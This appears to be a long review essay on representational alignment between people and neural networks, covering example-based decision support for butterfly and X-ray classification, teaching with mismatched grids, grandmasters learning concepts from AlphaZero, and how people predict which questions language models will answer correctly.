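A simulation with drawings of made-up insects makes it less likely that the human answers helped only by acting as extra labels. The simulated person compared insects using a weighted distance like Nosofsky's and chose the label of the more similar example. With an ordinary classifier's examples, this person got 90% right. Adding triplets that the researchers derived from the labels lowered the score to 72%. Adding triplets in which both candidates came from the same class, and so carried no information about labels, raised it to 96%.

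### Butterflies, moths and X-rays

The ordinary classifiers were 97.5% accurate on butterflies and moths and 97.3% accurate at telling pneumonia from healthy lungs in X-rays. In the main test, which Liu and colleagues call neutral decision support, participants saw the nearest example from each of the two classes and chose a label without seeing the network's own answer. Other groups saw random examples from each class, or a "persuasive" pair that combined the nearest example from the class the network predicted with the farthest from the other class.

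Each of the five butterfly groups had 30 people. The five X-ray groups had about 250 people in total after exclusions. None of them had medical training, and they first read a short introduction to chest X-rays. The table gives the percentage of pictures that people classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 77.5 | 65.9 |
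| Nearest, ordinary classifier | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Nearest, aligned network | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Persuasive, ordinary classifier | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Persuasive, aligned network | 97.8 | 90.0 |

The aligned network's nearest examples beat the ordinary classifier's by 34.8 percentage points on butterflies and 15.3 on X-rays. They beat random examples by 17.8 and 13.2 points. The comparison with random examples better shows how much the aligned network helped, because about half of the 34.8-point gap comes from the ordinary classifier doing worse than random. On X-rays, the ordinary classifier's examples were about as useful as random ones. Neural collapse may partly explain the ordinary classifier's poor results, since the tiny distances it leaves between images in the same class may have little to do with how the images look.

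It is less clear that the aligned examples worked because people found them more similar. When 30 people compared the two networks' nearest examples from the correct class, they preferred the aligned network's only 53% of the time. On X-rays the figure was 52%, indistinguishable from chance. According to a table in the study's appendix, the aligned X-ray networks also predicted new human similarity judgments no better than ordinary networks did (56% to 60% correct, against 57% to 59%), although the accompanying text gives higher figures.

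The butterfly result is also larger than in the researchers' simulation. They trained a network only on the human similarity judgments and used it to simulate a participant. The simulated participant scored 87.5% with either network's examples, while real people scored 95.3% with one and 60.5% with the other. The butterfly test had only 40 pictures, and everyone in a group relied on examples from the same trained network, so a few confusing examples could have lowered the whole group's score, however many people took part.

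An accuracy of 79.1% is impressive for people who had never learned to read an X-ray, but anyone who copied the classifier would have scored about 97%. Liu and colleagues are interested in cases where law or ethics requires a person to make the final decision. That person has to be able to disagree with the classifier for good reasons, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the examples helped.

### Persuading without justifying

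Suppose a person judges an X-ray to be 2 units from the most similar healthy X-ray and 9 units from the least similar one. For pneumonia X-rays, the distances are 3 and 8. The person chooses the diagnosis of whichever example looks closer.

| Policy | Distance to healthy example | Distance to pneumonia example | Person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 2 | 3 | Healthy, but a close call |
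| Persuasive, network predicts healthy | 2 | 8 | Clearly healthy |
| Persuasive, network predicts pneumonia | 9 | 3 | Clearly pneumonia |

The X-ray is the same in every row. Under the persuasive policy, the chosen examples convey the network's prediction but hide how close the decision was. That explains why people's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 90.0% on X-rays and came to match the network's on butterflies. Liu and colleagues advise against using this policy in practice. They included it to test whether a network can identify what looks similar to people, and the aligned network passed more clearly than the ordinary one.

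The insect simulation is a starker case. Head and body size determined the correct label, but one simulated person paid attention only to tail length and texture, which were irrelevant. This person got 76% right with neutral examples from the aligned network, about the same as with the ordinary classifier's, and 100% with persuasive examples. They were still comparing only irrelevant features, so they would presumably have followed a wrong prediction just as readily.

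Liu and colleagues describe another form of persuasion that doesn't need a faraway example. A developer could use one network to predict the label and a second, trained only on human similarity judgments, to find a similar-looking picture with that label. The picture would look like a reason for the prediction, even though the similarity measured by the second network played no part in the prediction. They argue that an example can justify a prediction only if it looks similar to the input in a person's eyes and comes from the space that the classifier used. This is their main argument for training one network both to predict labels and to match human similarity judgments.

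Better alignment can make people rely too much on a network, because one that predicts what people find similar can also make its mistakes look convincing. The study did not measure this directly, since its classifiers made hardly any errors for people to follow, about one in the 40 butterfly pictures.

### Near examples and typical ones

In a later study, many more of the network's labels were wrong. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to check a network's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India. The network had mislabelled half of the 36 digits. Each digit came with three examples of the class the network had chosen, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the label.

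One group saw the network's nearest neighbours in that class, and the other saw typical members. To find the typical members, the researchers made an average-looking image of each class by taking the median of every pixel, and identified the parts of the image that mattered most to the network. They then picked the training images that differed least from the average-looking one in those parts.

| | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
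| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from the new digit | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the average-looking image | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| Agreement when the network was right | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Agreement when the network was wrong | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The typical examples looked less like the new digit but helped people spot more errors. When a network mistakes a sloppy 4 for another digit, the 4's nearest neighbours in the wrong class may well be sloppy too, which makes the mistake look reasonable. A typical member of that class makes the mismatch easier to see. Liu and colleagues had assumed that an example meant to justify a label should look as much like the new digit as possible, but this similarity helps when the label is right and can hurt when it is wrong.

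The improvement was modest, and participants' trust in the system did not differ between the groups. Typicality may not fully explain the improvement. The published formula for choosing the typical examples doesn't include the new digit, so if the researchers applied it as written, people saw the same three pictures every time the network gave a given answer. Familiarity with those pictures could have made people faster and more accurate.

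### Similar cases for doctors

Clinical studies suggest that examples can make people too confident in a network even when they reflect how it made its prediction. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, describe a network that rates how likely a lung nodule is to be malignant. For each of several features that radiologists use, such as roundness or the sharpness of the edge, the network finds the closest of its learned prototypes and shows the real training image behind it. It then computes its rating from those prototypes, so the examples come from the space that produced the prediction, as Liu and colleagues require. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiologists found these explanations helpful and similar to how they decide, but the explanations could also make them more confident in the network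 when it was wrong.

Six radiologists are too few to settle much, and most studies in this area are similarly small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical image classifiers. About 65% had ten participants or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias. Explanations based on examples, which appeared in 11 studies, had the most consistently positive results. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, were much more common and often pleased doctors without improving their diagnoses.

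Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep doctors from accepting a machine's mistakes, and two of those found a benefit. One gave 16 doctors similar past cases instead of an explanation of the machine's output, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten doctors evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Both designs are closer to Liu and colleagues' neutral condition than to their persuasive one, since they leave the doctor to do the comparing. The reviewers suggest the designs worked because of this active comparison.

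The 11 studies provide less evidence than their number suggests. The largest had 118 non-expert participants and mainly measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. It also used counterfactuals (images altered to change the network's answer), which are quite different from past cases retrieved from an archive.

A program that retrieves similar cases can help people make much more accurate diagnoses. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices diagnosed lung diseases from 50 CT scans, first alone and then two months later with a program that found similar scans. Their accuracy rose from 18% to 84%, from 28% to 82% and from 44% to 90%. However, the program also included a textbook and let them narrow the options by entering facts such as whether the patient smoked, so the similar scans may account for only part of the improvement.

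It is also unclear whose sense of similarity a medical network should match. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated how similar retrieved chest scans were to the 50 scans used as queries. One scored 76% of the retrieved scans 4 or 5 out of 5, while the other scored only 53% that high. Liu and colleagues used judgments from laypeople, who may go by whatever stands out in an X-ray and miss the signs that matter. They expect expert judgments to give better representations but did not test this.

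The same radiologist may also need different kinds of similarity at different times. In *Mind the gap*, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) explain that a lesion's shape matters most for a diagnosis, its change in volume matters for judging a treatment, and its location can matter most in an emergency. Current systems use one latent space for all three, and none lets a doctor choose which kind of similarity to search by. The reviewers list this among the reasons no company sells such a system for clinical radiology, although 48% of European radiologists report using some kind of AI.

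None of the individual clinical studies described here compared an aligned network with an ordinary one, so Liu and colleagues' central result has not yet been tested with doctors. A test would need many cases that the network gets wrong, as Ford and Keane's had, to show whether alignment helps doctors catch errors or makes the errors more convincing.

### Teaching with mismatched grids

When the aim is to teach, the person has to work out a whole set of categories from a few examples. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which they could vary a teacher's accuracy and its alignment with the student separately. Teacher and student each have a grid of the same items, but the two grids may be arranged differently. The teacher, a computer program, knows the categories and reveals the label of one item from each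 category, choosing the item nearest the category's centre on its own grid. The student then labels the rest.

Correct labels can mislead a student who orders the items differently from the teacher. In one example, the teacher's row runs from A to F. A, B and C are red and D, E and F are blue, so the teacher reveals that B is red and E is blue. A student with the same row who gives every other item the colour of the nearest labelled one gets all four right. If C and D are swapped on the student's row, the student gets both wrong. If B and E are swapped instead, the student gets all four unlabelled items wrong.

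The researchers tested 480 people, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Half saw a blank 6-by-6 grid, where position was the only clue, and half saw a 7-by-7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs that varied in features such as neck length. The categories were either the quadrants of the grid or its columns. The researchers used six levels of alignment, which they calculated from how far the items on one grid had moved from their places on the other.

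People generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. The researchers reported that a teacher with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8 did about as well as one that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3. If this holds more widely, a tutor who knows less but sees the subject as the student does could be as useful as an expert who sees it differently.

However, no participant ever had a teacher who made errors. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so every teacher in the experiment was accurate. The researchers added the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct labels at random and marking people's answers against the changed labels. If a person originally got a share *a* of the answers right, the error rate is *e* and there are K categories, the expected new score is

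a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e / (K − 1)

With four categories and an error rate of 40%, someone who originally got 90% right would score about 55%, which includes right answers whose label stayed the same and wrong answers that became right by luck. The trade-off therefore combines a measured effect of alignment with a calculated penalty for errors. A teacher's actual errors could do more damage than the calculated penalty, because one wrong label on a revealed example could mislead a student about a whole category. Students who noticed a mistake might also stop believing the correct labels.

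The effect of alignment was less clear when the categories were columns. The correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs but only 0.59 for the blank grid, and with just six levels of alignment, 0.59 is not statistically significant. Many people didn't give items the label of the nearest example, and several filled the grid with tile-like patterns. Sucholutsky and colleagues think people strongly expect categories not to come in columns. If so, the student needs to expect categories of the right shape as well as share a layout with the teacher.

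The researchers studied larger classes only in simulation. Here the teacher adapted to its students by trying 100 random sets of examples, predicting how each student would respond to each set, and keeping the set with the best average. This worked very well for one student, but average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew and then levelled off. Every student receives the same examples, and a set that suits one student's grid may mislead another.

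They also simulated a school with 1,000 students and 30 teachers. Assigning students at random gave an average accuracy of 33%. In a school where students and teachers varied independently, the average rose to 39% both when every student went to the most accurate teacher and when students were matched to teachers by both accuracy and alignment. Matching helped the top tenth of students, who scored 61% instead of 57%. The best possible assignment would have averaged 49%, so alignment may matter more than this matching method could exploit.

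A grid makes alignment easy to control because the researchers decide where everything goes. In a real subject, someone would first have to find out how each student represents the material. The task also allows only one round of teaching, with no questions and no chance to correct a misunderstanding. The simulated students' grids never change, but real students can learn to see a subject differently, as chess grandmasters try to do when they study positions chosen from the play of the program AlphaZero.

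## Chess concepts that people do not have

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It plays better than any person, so its concepts may be sound even where they differ from human ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treat these differences as something people could learn from. They write H for what people know and M for what a machine knows. The two sets overlap, but H − M is known only to people and M − H only to the machine. Most research that explains networks in human terms covers only the overlap, so an idea in M − H goes unnoticed or gets the name of the nearest familiar idea, which loses whatever made it new.

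The main example in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised the champion Lee Sedol with its 37th move in their second game. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a person playing that move at one in 10,000.

A chess program may play a surprising move because it has a concept people lack, or because it calculates far more continuations than a person can. Nobody can teach a human player to calculate that much. Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas, and new ways of combining old ones, that people could learn.

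### From the network to a set of puzzles

AlphaZero's network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search then uses those estimates to try out sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and represent it as a direction in the network's latent space. They wanted concepts that guide whole plans, so they worked with sequences of positions:

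1. They collect positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagree about the best move. Ideas that matter there probably emerged late in training.
2. For each position, the search supplies the sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers and some clearly worse ones.
3. An optimisation program finds a direction that distinguishes the preferred sequence from the worse ones.
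4. A first filter keeps only concepts that another network can learn.
5. A second filter keeps only concepts that human games represent poorly.

The third step solves

minimise Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the list of numbers that represents the concept, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's representations of the preferred and the worse sequence at step t. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Minimising the total size of v limits the concept to a few of the network's numbers.

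As printed, the condition also allows a v made up entirely of zeros, so a working version has to require some minimum gap. Suppose that the gap is 1 and a layer has only three numbers:

| Step | Preferred sequence | Worse sequence | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) |

The smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which gives gaps of 2 and 1. The concept is whatever the second number records. A real layer can have 16,384 numbers, so it is easy to find a direction that fits only one plan.

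The first filter, which rejected 97.6% of the candidates, tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. The researchers find other positions, called prototypes, where the same v favours AlphaZero's plan. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these prototypes. It trains on some of them and is tested on the rest, while a control student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For the concepts that passed, 50 rounds of training on a few prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

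For the second filter, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from grandmasters' games. They extracted the main directions in which each set varies and tried to rebuild each concept from the first k of them:

novelty = error using k human-game directions − error using k AlphaZero-game directions

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. For example, if v is (1, 2), the main human direction is (1, 0) and the main AlphaZero direction is (0, 1), then for k = 1 the squared error is 4 with the human direction and 1 with the AlphaZero direction, so the novelty is 4 − 1 = 3. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that remained after the first one, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

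The filter tests whether a concept is "novel" by comparing it with a sample of human games, not with everything that players know, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. Positions from both human games and AlphaZero's games also pass through AlphaZero's network, which may represent some human ideas badly. The two sets of positions were also fairly similar. In the layer where the researchers found many of their concepts, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, a gap of about 5%.

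### The queen goes to c1

In one prototype of such a concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king on f8 (letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows). Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1, on White's back row, so that it can go to c4 on the other side of the board. The retreat takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but White has no way to break through near the king, and AlphaZero's search found no other plan that keeps White's advantage. In the main line it calculated, which is eight moves long, a rook and a bishop join the queen on the other side.

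In the longer preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that the grandmaster who analysed this position chose the capture on h5, believing it was the only way to equalise. They suspect that people who have started an attack on one side are reluctant to abandon it. They say the concept is roughly about manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

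Players have always been able to retreat a queen or shift play to the other side of the board, but recognising that this position calls for it is unfamiliar. Much of M − H, the set of concepts the machine has and people lack, could likewise consist of familiar dimensions weighted in a new way.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first chose moves without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles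 per player includes the repeats in the second phase, so each player saw 24 to 31 different positions.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players called some of the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one plan "not natural". In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop straight to e3, a sound developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. In one line, it lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. This player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four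 new ones afterwards.

Another concept involved taking space instead of winning back a lost pawn. Before the lesson, one player found AlphaZero's pawn move but didn't see the queen manoeuvre that was meant to follow. The player then missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle after the lesson.

### What four players can establish

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be luck. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain could still be statistically significant, but a cruder test gives weaker evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about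 11% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas some of the student networks were trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The grandmasters' scores may have risen simply because they learned to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet one. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and argue that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas. That is plausible, but even a world champion could learn what kind of answer to expect from a set of puzzles. Without recruiting more grandmasters, it would be better to teach each player half of the concepts and test them on all of the concepts. If scores rose more for the concepts a player had studied, a general change of attitude could not explain the difference.

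The scoring is also debatable, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong, adding, "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play." AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so it gains nothing by setting traps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating AlphaZero's preferences. But players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the third phase and then chose another, so the scores could also understate what they had learned.

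Even a real improvement would not show that a player had learned the concept as AlphaZero represents it. The researchers are unsure what some of the puzzles have in common. A player could solve several with a looser rule, such as improving the pieces before attacking, just as VGG-16's "animal" dimension fitted cages as well as animals. A stricter test would include similar-looking positions where the concept doesn't apply and the natural move is right.

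Press and Golubev used such lookalikes to test whether language models can put an engine's ideas into words. They gave the models positions that followed a strong move and positions that followed a weaker one, and asked for a property that only the first group had. Many answers were superficial, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", and also fitted similar positions without the advantage. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% when prompted directly and 29.6% when it first collected properties that are more common in winning positions. The scoring is strict, since it counts only the worst of three accuracies, and coin flips would average about 35%. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the second method 60% of the time, though the margin of error includes an even split. For now, examples may convey an engine's chess ideas better than words do.

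### Human concepts inside chess networks

Earlier work had focused on the overlap between human and machine knowledge. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read human concepts from the network, ranging from whether a player still has both bishops to how safe the king is. They could read many of these concepts at least partly, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. To tell what training had added, they also probed the raw board and an untrained network. AlphaZero's evaluations also implied piece values close to those that beginners learn.

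For most concepts, accuracy rose through about the first 10 of 20 layers and then levelled off or fell. The researchers also extracted recurring patterns from the later layers without using human labels, and most remained unexplained. Schut and colleagues later searched these later layers. However, some of what AlphaZero learns is an accident of training. In a well-known opening where experts consider two replies about equally good, two training runs strongly preferred one reply and two strongly preferred the other. A pattern missing from human games could likewise be an accident of one training run and teach little about chess.

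*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers tested six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are protected squares deep in the opponent's half. Probes for these concepts reached up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human ones.

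The researchers also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so memorised openings are useless. The network plays it much worse than standard chess. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions for the study. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent, averaged over the six concepts.

| Probe | Standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Chess960 only |
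| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse concept vector | 82 | 74 | 72 |
| Logistic regression | 77 | 69 | 65 |
| Small neural network | 62 | 55 | 60 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop from the first column to the second as 10% to 20% and take it as a sign of memorisation, but their figures for individual concepts show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. Some of the drop may also come from the probes, which were trained on one kind of position and tested on another. The Chess960-only probes were trained on just 40 positions per concept, compared with 100 for standard chess. The small neural network could read more of the transformer's state than the other probes but did worst on standard chess, which also suggests too little training data.

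The decline with depth has other possible explanations. Two of the six concepts are pawn advances on one side of the board, and the first two probes read the representation of the move itself. A probe might detect a pawn advance in an early layer simply because the move is a pawn advance. The researchers don't report the controls that McGrath and colleagues used, which would have helped rule this out. A deep layer may also hold a concept in a form that a simple probe cannot read, or may drop it after earlier layers have used it. Not all concepts fade with depth. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that in AlphaZero, the pair of bishops is clearest in the middle to late layers.

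### When a mismatch is worth keeping

A machine with unfamiliar concepts may also be useful to someone who never learns them. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 decisions right and a machine gets 85. They can gain more from working together if they make different mistakes.

| | Person shares all the machine's mistakes | Independent mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 80 | 68 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 12 |
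| Only the machine right | 5 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Best possible team score | 85 | 97 |

In the first case, the person cannot improve on the machine's score. In the second, the team could reach 97 if it chose the right partner in all 29 disagreements. Choosing at random would give 82.5, which is worse than the machine alone. If the person corrects 9 of the machine's 12 correctable errors and wrongly overrules it 4 times, the team gets 90. The team beats the machine only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce.

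*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives general conditions for people and machines to complement each other, which depend on each partner's ability to catch the other's errors. It also cites a proof that a rule for choosing between the partners based only on their overall accuracy generally cannot beat both of them, so the choice has to depend on the case. Two systems with different representations are more likely to make different errors, but they can still fail on the same cases.

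In eight "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, people could enter with a program as a partner. These teams consistently finished first, although the programs were already stronger than any person. The players said it helped to know what their program was good and bad at. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated these teams with Maia, a network trained to play like people, and Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, selected one of them. Shoresh and Loewenstein scored 1,000 games against another engine, counting a draw as half a win.

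| Player or team | Share of points |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, strong chess engine as manager | 48–50% |
| Team, manager trained only on the team's results | 54% |
| Team, manager that can simulate both partners and the opponent | 80% |

The strong engine would have scored 94% playing alone, but it was not the best manager because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when weaker players would. The trained manager never saw the two suggested moves and decided from the position alone which partner to trust, so knowing the partners helped more than extra chess skill. The 80% is not a realistic target, since no one can simulate an opponent exactly. The advantage also shrank as Leela got stronger. Both practical managers still beat the better partner when Leela was moderately stronger, but neither did with much stronger versions.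 Maia only imitates people, so these results don't show how well a person would do as manager.

Experiments with people are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.35). The researchers' 2024 analysis of mostly older systems found the same pattern, with g = −0.23 for teams against the better partner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this average combined two opposite results: teams did better than the stronger partner alone when that was the person (g = 0.46) and worse when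 it was the AI (g = −0.54).

AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the authors checked only small samples by hand. None of these averages isolates the effect of different representations, but they do show that people often fail to use the differences that exist. Teams did better in studies where the two partners handled different parts of a task, although those studies may also have differed in other ways. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a much more accurate machine can discourage people from correcting it. Teams could still do better than either partner alone despite some over-reliance, as long as human and machine errors were sufficiently unrelated.

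A machine can also help people decide when to defer to it, even if it doesn't use their concepts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment with AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one. For each rise of 10 percentage points in that chance, the team's accuracy relative to its better member was about 2 points higher. A useful confidence signal therefore seems to recover some, but not much, of the value of a mismatch.

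Grandmasters who study AlphaZero's puzzles avoid the problem of deferring to a machine, because they make their later decisions alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes this as combining human and machine abilities over time instead of at the moment of decision. However, learning from a mismatch can make it less useful for teamwork. A player who absorbs AlphaZero's ideas may get stronger but also become more likely to share its blind spots.

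## Predicting what a language model will get right

To correct a machine's mistakes, people need some idea of where to expect them. A language model will attempt almost any task, and nobody can test it on all of them first, so people try a few questions and generalize from the results. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage school arithmetic, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. This is a sensible way to judge another person, but using it on a model assumes that tasks people find similar are also similar for the model.

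### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these inferences in an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and the survey never named the model.

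Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages and repeatedly trained BERT, the older language model that did well on word categories, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, the final version ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A formula that used only whether the model had answered the other question correctly scored 60%, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task scored 69%. People's inferences are therefore fairly regular and depend on more than the subject of the questions.

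Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones did. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer to an easy question about colours would probably change people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but that a correct answer would do little to change them.

A small follow-up suggests that these inferences work better for judging people than for judging models. Respondents judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had given them, so they couldn't apply different rules to each. Their confidence tracked accuracy better when the answers came from people. Only 15 people supplied the human answers.

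### Projecting human difficulty

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for a machine. They used 414 school maths problems, on which ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82% and people averaged 67%. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Yet for every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' confidence in ChatGPT fell by about 3 points, roughly half the 6.5-point fall in their confidence in another person.

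In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and saw the result each time. The problems came from two sets:

| Problems | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

With ten easy problems and ten hard ones, the best policy is to give people the easy ones and the AI the hard ones, which gets 14.4 right on average. Giving the AI everything gets 13.2. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had just under 60 people. People seem to infer that a system that is good at hard problems must be better at easy ones too, and a human-like presentation encourages the mistake.

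Dreyfuss and Raux also studied similarity between texts. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat and about baby food are equally useless, but a person would find the first much closer to the question. In a field experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. Of those who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so a strange mistake was poor evidence of its overall quality.

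### When a better model fits expectations worse

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can give a user worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The user correctly uses the first model only for arithmetic, and it gets every question right. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, the user trusts it with all three subjects. If the user asks ten questions in each subject, the second model gets 20 of 30 right.

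To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT's predictions to estimate people's beliefs and compared them with the answers of eight models:

score = average of [y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] / average of [y + α(1 − y)]

y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the estimated belief that the answer is right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user who gives wrong answers this weight would rely on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table gives the scores of four of the models at three of these thresholds.

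| Model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. Llama 2 correctly answered an economics question about saving but got a line of basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one player's position in a football puzzle but failed a nearly identical puzzle about a teammate.

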